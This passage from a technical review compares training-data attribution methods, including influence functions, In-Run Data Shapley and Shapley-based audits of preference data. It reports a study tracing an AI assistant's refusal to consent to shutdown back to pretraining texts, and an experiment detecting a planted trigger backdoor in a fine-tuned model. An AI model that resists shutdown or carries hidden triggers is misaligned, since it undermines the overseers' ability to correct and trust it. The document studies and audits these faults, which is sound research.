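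Another result is hard to reconcile with the earlier work. Ding and colleagues searched about 1,000 training texts for the source of a nearly verbatim copy. The source ranked 3rd on average with the Adam formula but only 166th with the plain one. Wang, Mittal and colleagues had used the plain formula on a model also trained with AdamW, and it ranked such sources first out of 320,000. Something other than the optimiser, such as the length of training or an implementation detail, probably explains part of this gap.

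The most relevant experiment for tracing behaviours is a deletion test on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Ding and colleagues trained a small language model on 5,000 sentences with AdamW, deleted some of them according to their Adam scores, and retrained. Accuracy, averaged over three seeds, was as follows:

| Share deleted | Highest scores deleted | Random deletion | Lowest scores deleted |
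| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 88.8% |
| 20% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| 30% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 86.8% |

The order is right in every row, but deleting the highest-scoring sentences lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points more than random deletion, or about 6 to 13 of the 872 test sentences. Ding and colleagues tested the plain formula only on models trained with plain gradient descent, so the experiment doesn't show that the formula would have chosen worse sentences for the AdamW model.

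### Credit depends on the order of training

In the one-parameter example, suppose A and B appear in successive updates instead of the same one. A moves w from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the test loss by 0.375. B then moves w to 0.75 and lowers the loss by a further 0.094. These reductions are their second-order In-Run scores, so A scores four times as high as B although the two are identical. Deleting either one would raise the final loss by the same 0.094, because the other would still move w to 0.5. Retraining on every coalition would give both a Shapley value of 0.234.

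The difference arises because each update's game starts from the parameters that the real run had reached. The game measures A's effect at that moment, but does not account for B, which would have had much the same effect later. An In-Run score therefore records how the behaviour developed in one run, and is not a direct answer to the counterfactual question.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues found that the average score of texts from each part of the Pile moved towards zero over the first 10,000 updates. An auditor who selects the examples with the highest scores may therefore pick too many from early in training.

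Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, come closer to estimating the effect of deletion. They estimate how the final model would differ if one example were left out of the update in which it appeared and training then continued as before. Their method multiplies the example's gradient by a correction for every later update. An early text on quantum computing, for instance, ends up with little influence if many later texts also cover the subject. In a 410-million-parameter language model, influence was high during a brief warm-up, dropped sharply, and then gradually rose until the end of training. An auditor using this method would therefore pay much more attention to late examples than an auditor using In-Run scores.

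However, this is a leave-one-out score, so it is a poor guide to groups of near-duplicates. Deleting both A and B raises the final loss by 0.469, which is exactly the sum of their In-Run scores, but their leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.188. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, states that its methods assume leave-one-out effects roughly add up, which they don't here. In-Run scores may therefore work better for whole sources or clusters than for single examples. They can still overstate a group's importance if the remaining data would have taught the same behaviour without it.

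### Limits for an auditor

In-Run scoring needs the test texts before training starts, but developers often discover an unwanted behaviour only after release, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and using them to approximate the scores later. Wang, Song and colleagues warn that this adds complexity and might be unreliable. Their own method instead stores a compressed vector for each training example, and developers can later compare these vectors with any test text. For the 410-million-parameter model, trained on 1% of the Pile, the vectors took up 171 GB.

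For fine-tuning, the simplest solution is to repeat the run with the test texts included, which takes about as much compute as one more fine-tuning run. The repeat must use the same data order and random seed, or the results will apply to a different model. For pretraining, this solution would require repeating the whole pretraining run, with all the compute that takes.

The utility also has to be differentiable, so an auditor would use log-odds instead of a judged rate. The auditor can score the sycophantic and honest answers separately and subtract the honest score from the sycophantic one. The results add up to the total change in log-odds during training.

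Another limit is that the scores describe only one run. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) contrasts this with attribution that averages over all the runs a training procedure might have produced. Wang, Mittal and colleagues' method makes its scores deterministic by holding the randomness of training fixed, and a different seed would give different scores. They count this determinism as an advantage over Shapley values from retraining. Relying on one run is acceptable for explaining a model that people already use, but it is a weakness when choosing data to delete, because the retrained model will follow a different path. Averaging the scores over ten runs would reduce the problem and still take far less compute than training thousands of models.

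Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the model generates its own training data. Deleting an early example can change the answers the model later produces and learns from. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* points out that run-specific methods such as In-Run Data Shapley assume that removing an example leaves the source of future data unchanged. They would miss this effect in the final training stage of a model like Olmo 3.

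## Influence functions and how they differ from semivalues

In-Run Data Shapley needs the test texts before training starts, whereas influence functions work on a finished model and need no retraining. They estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s, and researchers have applied it to deep learning since 2017.

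### From one example's weight to a score

Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the total loss over the data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the standard derivation. It has four steps:

1. Give example i a little extra weight, ε. Training now minimises the total loss plus ε times the loss on example i.
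2. At a minimum the gradient is zero. The extra weight adds ε g(i) to it, where g(i) is the gradient of the loss on example i, so the parameters must move by some small amount Δ to bring it back to zero.
3. Moving by Δ changes the gradient of the total loss by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, or curvature matrix, of the training loss. Setting HΔ + ε g(i) = 0 gives Δ = −ε H⁻¹g(i).
4. The behaviour U changes by its own gradient times this move, or −ε ∇U·H⁻¹g(i).

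Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1. The estimated contribution of example i is therefore

φ(i) = −∇U·H⁻¹g(i)

This estimates the leave-one-out score. If U is the negative of the loss on a test text, the formula becomes g(test)·H⁻¹g(i), which is the first-order In-Run score for a single update with H⁻¹ in place of the learning rate. The inverse curvature accounts for how strongly the training data constrain the parameters. The same push from extra weight on one example moves the model much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it rises steeply.

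### EK-FAC

H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries. An older method called LiSSA avoids storing the matrix by repeating a cheap update, but often needs thousands of repetitions for each behaviour, each at least as expensive as computing a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC, which makes H manageable through a series of approximations:

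1. Replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters. This matrix never has negative curvature. Adding a small constant to its diagonal, called damping, ensures that it has an inverse.
2. Ignore interactions between layers, leaving one block per layer.
3. Within a layer, assume that the inputs and the output derivatives are statistically independent. The block then splits into one small matrix for each.
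4. Keep the principal directions that these two matrices imply, but measure how much gradients really vary along each direction. This last correction distinguishes EK-FAC from the simpler K-FAC.

For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full block would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small matrices together have about 10 million.

Once the curvature has been computed, the software calculates H⁻¹∇U once for each behaviour and takes its dot product with the gradient of every candidate training text. Computing those gradients then takes the most computation. Grosse and colleagues used each gradient for dozens of behaviours, but could still search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

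### Assumptions that fail in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. Large networks usually have many equally good solutions, so H may have no inverse. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum, but developers normally stop earlier, when the loss may still curve downwards in some directions. It also treats deleting training examples as a small change, which is reasonable for one example in a million but not for a large group.

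Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix make the formula computable, but they change what it estimates. Grosse and colleagues call the new target the *proximal Bregman response function*. It gives the effect of adjusting the trained model to put more or less weight on one example, while penalising large changes to its parameters and outputs. They found that EK-FAC approximates this target about as accurately as LiSSA does. They did not test how well the target matches retraining, and expected it to miss large reorganisations of the model during training.

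Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) partly defend influence functions in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They derive the functions without assuming a single minimum, as the limit of a method that follows a small change in the data through every step of training. Their framework predicts how the data affect the range of models that training might produce.

A score from one model can still mislead, because it can depend on the order of the training data. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and swapped the order of two images. One image had high influence when it came early in training and much less when it came later.

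Averaging over seeds helps, but Panda and colleagues point out that an average can lose a useful distinction. Suppose deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in 10% of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average effects are equal, but someone who plans to retrain once should delete the first. Semivalues have the same problem because they use average utilities.

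### The anti-shutdown query

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had stopped at 300 million. In their best-known example, an AI assistant refuses a user's request to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoys living and learning. They looked for the pretraining texts that most increased the probability of this answer.

For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science fiction passage in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports a similar trend across languages. The top ten English texts also influenced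 Korean and Turkish translations of the exchange, with a stronger effect in larger models.

Influence followed a power law, so a small fraction of the texts accounted for most of it. But no single text had much influence, and the model did not seem to be reproducing particular passages. This suggests that deleting a handful of pretraining documents may not remove a behaviour.

Word order also mattered. A text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing the order reduced the influence almost to zero.

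The results support the idea that the model was imitating characters from texts in its training data, but they do not show that those texts caused the refusal, because Grosse and colleagues did not retrain a model without them. The assistant that gave the answer had also been fine-tuned, whereas the scores describe the pretrained model and leave out any effect of the fine-tuning data.

### A redundant pair

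A model with one parameter, w, shows how the methods treat duplicates. Let the behaviour be w. Examples A and B are identical, each with loss ½(1 − w)², so both pull w towards 1. The rest of the training data have loss ⅛w², which pulls w weakly towards 0. The value of w that minimises the total loss is 0 with neither example, 0.8 with one of them and 0.889 with both.

With both present, the gradient of A's loss is −0.111 and the total curvature is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, so A's influence score is 0.111/2.25 = 0.049.

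| Method | Score of A and of B | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence function | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Shapley or Banzhaf | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| Effect of deleting both | | 0.889 |

The influence score is low because B remains in the data, as with leave-one-out. It is even lower than the leave-one-out score because the formula keeps the curvature fixed. Deleting A also removes A's share of the curvature, so the remaining loss is less curved and w moves further than the formula predicts.

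Larger clusters widen the gap. With 100 copies, each has a Shapley value of about 0.01 and an influence score of about 0.000025. The Banzhaf value, at about 0.0001, is much closer to the influence score than to the Shapley value. An auditor who suspects a large cluster of near-duplicates would therefore gain little by switching from influence functions to Banzhaf values, unless they treat each cluster as one player.

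Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the error from fixed curvature by computing each score with the curvature that would remain after deleting that example. In the pair, this multiplies A's score by 1.8 and gives exactly the leave-one-out score of 0.089. They tested the method with logistic regression on fixed features from images, text and sound, deleting up to 5% of the training data. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects of deletion, while the rescaled ones were close to the results of retraining. However, their guarantee requires examples to affect the model in nearly unrelated ways, and near-duplicates violate this condition. For A and B, the rescaled scores still add up to only 0.178.

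*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples in a group. On six combinations of datasets and small models, this predicted the effect of deleting groups much better than adding up ordinary influence scores. When used to choose instruction data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the method beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks, while selection by ordinary influence did worse than random selection.

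But the extra term comes from the curvature of the behaviour measure, not from changes in the curvature of the training loss. It would be zero for A and B, because the behaviour there is just w. Such a correction can therefore miss redundancy that arises in training.

### Point-by-point comparison

| | Influence functions | Semivalues from retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | A small change in one example's weight, with all other data present | Adding the example to many different coalitions and averaging |
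| Redundancy | Near-duplicates hide one another's effect | Coalitions without the duplicates reveal the effect, though large clusters can still score low |
| Groups | Scores add up, and can greatly underestimate the effect of deleting near-duplicates | A group can be a single player; sums of separate scores can still mislead |
| Random seed | Scores describe one trained model unless the auditor averages several | The definition averages over seeds, but estimates for single examples are noisy |
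| Cost | One or two passes over the data to fit the curvature, then a gradient for each candidate | From dozens of training runs for groups to millions for single examples |
| Gradients | Need the model's parameters and a differentiable behaviour measure | Work with any number, including a judged rate |
| Use after training | Need the final model and its training data | Need the data, the training procedure and enough compute to repeat it |

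Two methods can disagree even when both are exact, because their counterfactuals differ. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* with a logistic regression on images of clothing, a model simple enough for exact calculation. The ranking by influence function was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking by the effect of a single gradient step on each example. So a disagreement between influence scores and Shapley values doesn't necessarily mean that either calculation is wrong. An auditor needs a removal test to tell which ranking is more useful.

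The choice of behaviour measure matters here too. Li, Zhao and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and tried to find them with influence functions computed with LiSSA. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.2 here for a random one. Average precision was 0.54 when the behaviour measure was the loss on trusted images, 0.42 when it was the score of the correct class, and 0.59 when it was that score minus the highest score for a wrong class. For TracIn, which uses no curvature matrix, the score of the correct class worked best.

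The effect was larger in Qwen3-8B, a language model they fine-tuned to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. TracIn's average precision at finding the harmful examples was 0.48 with the loss on the whole response and 0.87 with the score of the answer token alone. Three other gradient methods reached at most 0.22 with any measure. Deleting the top 10% of examples in TracIn's best ranking reduced the trigger's success rate from 81% to about 5%. This is encouraging for gradient attribution, but the target was a single answer token, which is much easier to specify than sycophancy.

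### Whether better curvature gives better scores

A more accurate H might not help, since the assumptions behind influence functions fail. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using small networks and 1,797 images of digits. For each setting, they trained about 5,000 models on random halves of the data and measured how well the sum of the included examples' scores predicted each half's result, averaged over 50 seeds.

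More accurate curvature generally gave better predictions. The exact Hessian did about as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix or better, followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Which approximation did the most damage depended on how long the network had trained. In an eight-layer network after 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused 72% of the loss in prediction quality between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. After 1,000 passes it caused only 5%, while ignoring interactions between layers caused 47%. Language models see most of their pretraining data only a few times, so the result after 10 passes may be more relevant to them, though these networks were tiny.

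This test is closely related to semivalues, because Banzhaf values are the weights that best fit results on random coalitions, which contain about half the data. Influence scores therefore do well on the test roughly to the extent that they are proportional to Banzhaf values. When they do well, an auditor could use them in place of Banzhaf values to save computation. A high result would not make them a good substitute for Shapley values, which give much more weight to small coalitions.

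### Tests on language models

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested influence functions on data whose effect they had established by retraining. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. One construction involved words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative context. Removing the sentences with this construction lowered accuracy on it from 86% to 54%, close to chance. For what the model learned only when the removed sentences were present, they then counted how many of the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest came from the removed set.

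For the best method, the share was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", where plain word matching reached 100%. For facts, the share was at most 35%. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three gradient methods.

A sentence from outside the removed set may still be a correct result. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct. But for facts, most of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed. They also did not retrain without these sentences, so the sentences' real effect is unknown.

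Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared attribution methods with simpler alternatives on three tasks: selecting training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. No method was best on all three. For the safety task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version also contained safe look-alikes, such as refusals of toxic requests. Average precision, for which random ranking would score about 0.01 or less, was as follows for Llama-3.2-1B:

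| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With safe look-alikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS, a gradient method for fine-tuning data | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.609 | 0.334 |

The classifier does not depend on the trained model, so its success shows that the unsafe examples were recognisable from their text, which is often not the case for data that cause sycophancy. The table is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would rank on less obvious data. The drop in the last column still counts against influence functions. A refusal should make an unsafe answer less likely, so a high score for a refusal is probably an error rather than a hidden influence.

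Gradient methods traced facts better than word matching once Jiao and colleagues had changed names in the supporting texts so that shared words no longer revealed the answer. For Llama-3.2-1B, EK-FAC placed 49% of the supporting texts in its top 50, compared with 24% for word matching. In data selection for pretraining, a simple classifier for educational value beat gradient similarity with about a tenth of the compute. An auditor should therefore run a classifier or a similarity search first, and use influence functions when the training data that caused a behaviour may not resemble it.

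### Compressed gradients for large models

Storing gradients becomes impractical as models grow. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples would take up 140 terabytes. A common way to compress gradients is to multiply each one by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. Dot products between the short vectors approximate those between the full gradients.

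Ran and colleagues go further and use only the output layer, where the gradient for each token is the product of the model's prediction error and its final internal state. Both are available without computing gradients through the rest of the network. Their method, RISE, worked on models of up to 32 billion parameters. On a 1-billion-parameter model, it needed 28 to 112 times less storage than RapidIn, an earlier compression method.

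Because RISE relies on output-layer gradients, it may miss the influences that matter most for safety. Anthropic found that the top and bottom layers mainly captured wording, while the middle layers captured more abstract themes. Ran and colleagues partly address this by treating errors on related words as similar. With this change, "Feline dozing on coverlet" rose from sixth to fourth of seven candidates for a query about a cat sleeping on a blanket, but that is still a match between paraphrases. The link between a refusal to shut down and a story about a man dying in the desert is more abstract, and output-layer gradients may miss it. RISE also leaves out the curvature matrix, so its scores are closer to TracIn's than to EK-FAC's.

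## Shapley-based audits of alignment data

No published study appears to have used Shapley or Banzhaf values to trace sycophancy or deception in a language model to its training data. There is one small experiment on unsafe output, but it used four data sources and did not test whether removing data changed the behaviour.

A few other studies are related, but none uses Shapley or Banzhaf values to audit training data. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses Banzhaf values to study anchoring bias, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it, but assigns them to four parts of the prompt. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces harmful answers to 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones, but uses gradients of the model's internal representations. Jiao and colleagues compared attribution methods on unsafe data but did not include a semivalue.

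The most relevant work applies Shapley values to alignment data, the examples and preferences that shape how a model treats its users. The aim is mostly to identify good data, but an auditor could use the same methods to find the data that cause a fault.

### One trained model per source

UltraFeedback is a public collection of preference data whose prompts come from several older datasets. In *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning*, Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann (2025) treated these sources as players. Their revised paper, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, uses nine players, which form 511 non-empty coalitions. Computing exact Shapley values would normally take 511 rounds of preference training, but their method takes nine, one for each source.

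The saving comes from the form of the DPO loss. It depends only on how far training has shifted the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to a reference model. If training reaches the exact minimum, a source produces the same shift whichever model it starts from. Suppose a developer trains on the sources one after another, each time using the latest model as the new reference. The shifts then add up, and the score of answer y to prompt x under coalition S is

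s(S) = log π₀(y|x) + Σ [log πᵢ(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)], summed over the sources i in S

Here π₀ is the starting model and πᵢ is the model trained on source i alone. The score differs from the coalition model's true log-probability by the same constant for every answer to the prompt, so both give the same ranking of answers.

For example, suppose the log-odds of a sycophantic over an honest answer are −1 in the starting model, −0.2 after training on source A alone and −0.5 after training on source B alone. The shifts are 0.8 and 0.5, so the log-odds after training on both are −1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.3. Training on both sources makes the sycophantic answer more likely than the honest one, although training on either alone does not.

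Real training stops short of the exact minimum, so Tamine and colleagues trained some coalitions in full and compared them with the reconstructions. They used four small models, coalitions of three, six and nine sources, three training orders for each coalition, and the IPO loss, a close relative of DPO. They measured the average error in the log-odds of the better answer over the worse one on 512 held-out preference pairs. For comparison, they repeated the same training with three random seeds and measured how much the results differed. In every case, the reconstruction error and the effect of changing the training order were each at most twice this variation between seeds. Two of the models showed a similar pattern with DPO.

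This is good evidence that the reconstruction works for single coalitions, but its errors may be harder to average out than ordinary training noise. The model for one source contributes to all 256 coalitions that contain that source, so an error in that model affects all of them. If the 511 models were trained separately, such errors would mostly cancel. The Banzhaf value therefore loses most of its advantage here, because that advantage comes from averaging out independent errors. An auditor could estimate how large the shared errors are by repeating the nine runs with a few more seeds.

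### Redundant sources

Developers usually mix their preference data and train on everything at once, which the additive formula does not describe exactly. The difference matters most for redundant sources. If two sources are exact copies, then under the formula, training on the second after the first shifts the log-odds by the same amount again. But training on a mixture of the two has the same minimum as training on one, so the second copy adds nothing.

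Tamine and colleagues compared the two procedures on SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters. The difference between the procedures was 1.20 times the ordinary variation for three sources, 1.28 times for six and 1.43 times for nine. The resulting models preferred different answers on 1.3% to 3.0% of the held-out pairs. This is close agreement, but the test included no sources that an auditor would expect to be near-copies of one another.

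Under the additive formula, all semivalues coincide when the utility is the log-odds of one fixed answer over another, as they do in the first-order version of In-Run Data Shapley. They equal the shift in the source's own model, so the Shapley value adds nothing beyond that shift. Semivalues differ only when the utility, such as a reward or a rate, does not rise in proportion to the log-odds.

### Shapley values under three reward models

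In their main application, Tamine and colleagues drew 16 answers of up to 64 tokens from the starting model for each test prompt. For every coalition, they picked the answer with the highest reconstructed score, had a reward model rate it, and used the average rating as the utility. They evaluated all 512 coalitions, including the empty one, so the Shapley values are exact for the reconstructed game.

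Repeating this with three reward models gave broadly similar values. Sources with a large positive value under one reward model tended to have a positive value under the others. ShareGPT and UltraChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, had values clearly different from those of the other sources under one of the three. Most of the sources derived from FLAN, a collection of conventional language tasks, had values near zero. Computing Banzhaf values would require no further training, since only the weights on the coalitions change.

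To study sycophancy, an auditor could replace the reward model with a judge that labels sycophantic answers. The main obstacle is that the method can only score given answers, not generate new ones. Generating text requires a probability for each next token, which the reconstruction could supply only by adding up the scores of every possible continuation. So if none of a prompt's 16 answers is sycophantic, no coalition can choose a sycophantic one. If the starting model gives such answers 1% of the time, about 85% of prompts will have none among their 16. The audit would therefore barely detect a behaviour that training newly creates. Adding a prewritten sycophantic answer and a matched honest one to each set would solve this, but the audit would then test only those wordings.

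### A small test on harmlessness

The experiment on unsafe output comes from the first version of the paper. Tamine and colleagues trained SmolLM with DPO separately on each of four UltraFeedback sources. For each coalition of sources, they combined the sources' LoRA parameters, generated answers to 128 prompts, and scored the answers with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

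Evol-Instruct, a collection of machine-written instructions, made answers more helpful but had the most negative Shapley value for harmlessness. A FLAN source also lowered harmlessness slightly. UltraChat mainly raised harmlessness. ShareGPT raised both helpfulness and harmlessness, but helpfulness more.

The evidence for this result is weak, although it is the kind of result an auditor would want. The prompts came from other parts of UltraFeedback, so they were not designed to elicit dangerous answers. The additive formula applies to the log-probabilities of whole answers and does not justify combining parameters. Nobody retrained the model on the other three sources to see whether it became safer. The revised paper uses general reward models instead and no longer generates answers from combined models.

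### Showing a record in the prompt

Nine sources are few enough to train on separately, but a preference collection can contain more than 100,000 records. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) scores single records without training. It puts one record into the prompt as an example and measures how the example changes the model's prediction for a similar record.

For each target record, the players are the 15 records with the most similar prompts. A coalition S is a set of these neighbours placed in the prompt before the target's question x. The utility is log P(y | S, x), the log-probability of the target's recorded answer y. Song and colleagues compute only the first term of each neighbour's Shapley value, which is the change in utility from a prompt with no examples to one with only that neighbour. This takes 16 passes through the model for each target, one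 without an example and one for each neighbour.

This first term is itself a semivalue that puts all its weight on the empty coalition. It is the opposite extreme from leave-one-out and cannot detect redundancy. In the earlier three-example fine-tuning set, it would give A and B 20 points each, although together they add only 22.

Song and colleagues derive two scores from these changes. A record's outgoing score is the average change it causes in the predictions for other records. Its incoming score is the average change its neighbours cause in the prediction of its own answer. They then standardise both scores against the record's neighbourhood. Only the outgoing score treats the record as a player and measures its contribution.

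They first checked the shortcut on HelpSteer2, a set of answers that people rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. For 200 targets, they estimated the full in-context Shapley values from 20 random orders of the neighbours, which took 19 times as much computation as the shortcut. The rank correlation between the shortcut and the estimate averaged 0.66 and was positive for every target. They compare this with the correlation of 0.73 between two halves of the estimate, but each half used only ten orders and so was noisier than the whole. After a standard correction for this, a perfect shortcut would have reached about 0.92, so the shortcut misses a good part of the ranking.

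Nearest-neighbour Shapley, an older method that calculates exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, did far worse. Its values had a correlation of 0.0003 with the in-context values across 1,960 examples. A record gets a higher value when its rating matches those of its neighbours, so a bad answer with a high rating scores well if its neighbours are also rated highly. This comparison shows that the older method does not predict influence in a prompt, but not which method better predicts influence in training.

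### Cost and the search for wrong labels

The 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference collection, give the following costs:

| Method | GPU hours | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-context scores | 9.7 | Measured |
| Each pair's loss after 600 steps of DPO | 8.4 to 12.4 | Measured |
| TracIn with three checkpoints | 100.5 | Projected |
| Retraining-based Shapley, 100 runs | 2,600 | Projected |

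Song and colleagues did not run the last two methods, so the table compares how much computation they need but not their accuracy. The figure in the last row is also far too low for scoring single pairs, because one random order of 160,800 players would take about that many training runs. The most informative comparison is with the second row, a pair's loss partway through ordinary DPO training. This loss picked out wrong labels somewhat better than the incoming score did (AUROC 0.706 against 0.657, where 0.5 is chance), but it is available only after training has begun.

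To find errors in HelpSteer2, Song and colleagues looked at 8,433 top-rated answers and flagged 344 with very low outgoing scores. They matched these with similar low-rated answers, which gave 70 pairs. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, to check whether the two ratings in each pair contradicted each other. It found contradictions in 18 of the 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 random pairs. Some of the top-rated answers contained invented citations or wrong calendar dates.

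For HH-RLHF they used the incoming score and flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme values in either direction. Gemini found 32.4% of them wrongly labelled, compared with 14.9% of random pairs, an enrichment of 2.2 times. A separate check on about 350 pairs from each group compared the two scores:

| Group of HH-RLHF pairs | Share with a wrong label |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 19.7% |
| Lowest outgoing scores | 19.2% |
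| Highest outgoing scores | 18.0% |
| Lowest incoming scores | 32.1% |
| Highest incoming scores | 36.6% |

On preference data, the score derived from the Shapley value did no better than chance. The positive results came from the incoming score, which measures how well a label fits the model's predictions and the neighbouring labels, so it is a consistency check rather than an attribution score. The outgoing score did succeed on HelpSteer2, but that result depends on 18 confirmed pairs.

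Some of the errors concern safety. In one pair from the test set, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is all right to drive. The human label ranks an answer that suggests trying to drive as a test above one that recommends a bus or an Uber. The training set contained similar errors, in which raters preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal, along with invented facts, needless evasions and answers that broke off mid-sentence.

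Gemini's verdicts are uncertain. For the test set, Song and colleagues also used Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, and all three models agreed on only 48% of pairs. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in that set, but only 38 were confirmed by all three models.

### Retraining on the cleaned data

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of HH-RLHF. They measured how often each model favoured the better answer, both on a test set with Gemini's corrections and on the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed.

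| Training data | Corrected test set (8,486 pairs) | Reversed labels only (142 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 69.18% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 69.57% | 71.83% |
| Nearly all flagged pairs deleted | 69.71% | 72.54% |
| Wrong labels reversed, or deleted if both answers were bad | 69.77% | 70.42% |

The gains are small, at most 3.5 percentage points (five pairs) on the reversed labels. The untrained base model also scored 69.18% on the corrected test set, so a whole round of preference training barely changes this measure. A replication gives firmer support. Its runs started from a shared checkpoint and completed the last part of training on either repaired or unchanged data, with five seeds for each. Accuracy on the reversed labels was 3.6 points higher with repaired data, and every repaired run beat every unchanged one. On the whole corrected test set, the difference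 was 0.15 points.

The experiment does not meet the standard of a removal test because it did not include a version of the data with an equal number of random pairs deleted. Its outcome measure was agreement with preference labels, so it is unknown whether the cleaned data made the model less likely to give dangerous advice.

### Whether influence in a prompt predicts influence in training

An example in a prompt and an example in the training data can both teach a model a pattern, so we can reasonably expect some connection between the two. Song and colleagues offer indirect evidence. Early in DPO training, 56.7% of the confirmed errors had gradients that opposed the direction the model later moved, compared with 37.0% of clean pairs. By the end, the model had in effect learned the opposite of the wrong labels. Among flagged pairs that Gemini judged consistent, 44.9% had opposing gradients,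 so flagging alone picked up part of the effect.

This shows that the wrong labels conflicted with the rest of the data, but not how much they changed the trained model. A label that the model does not readily learn may have had little effect. The outgoing score, which is supposed to measure a record's influence, has even less support. The model ended up with a slightly lower loss on the pairs with the lowest outgoing scores (0.509) than on clean pairs (0.543), although the lowest-scoring pairs should be bad examples.

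There are also reasons to expect the two kinds of influence to differ:

- The prompt tells the model to take the example into account. Its effect therefore partly reflects the model's willingness to imitate an example, which training data do not depend on in the same way.
- A single example can have a strong effect in a prompt even if it is one of thousands of near-duplicates in the training data, where deleting it would change nothing.
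- The method compares only records with similar prompts. In emergent misalignment, insecure code changes answers to questions that have nothing to do with code, and the method would never compare the two.

A direct test would divide a fine-tuning set into about 20 groups, estimate each group's Banzhaf value by retraining, and check whether the in-context scores predict how the groups rank. Until someone does this, in-context scores, which take little compute, are best used to choose records for closer inspection, because they are weak evidence that a record caused a behaviour.

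### FreeShap and scores that change sign

An earlier method, FreeShap, has better evidence from retraining, but only for classification. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Helpful or Harmful Data?* after noticing that the same training example could look helpful in one dataset and harmful in another drawn from the same source. For instance, an ambiguous film review labelled positive might lower accuracy in most datasets but raise it in one with few positive reviews.

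An example is consistently harmful if its expected marginal contribution is negative at every coalition size. Its score in a particular dataset can still be positive. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most the variance of the score divided by the square of its mean. Leave-one-out uses only the largest coalition, where redundancy brings the mean close to zero and the variance tends to be highest. Shapley values also include smaller coalitions, where the mean is further from zero and the variance is smaller. This argument compares upper bounds on the probabilities, so it makes the Shapley value's advantage plausible but doesn't prove it.

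Wang and colleagues tested it by placing each of 50 examples in five different datasets and counting how many examples did not keep the same sign in all five:

| Task | Leave-one-out, 500 examples | Shapley, 500 examples | Leave-one-out, 2,000 examples | Shapley, 2,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 86% | 30% | 90% | 46% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 98% | 18% | 100% | 44% |
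| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 96% | 28% | 90% | 48% |
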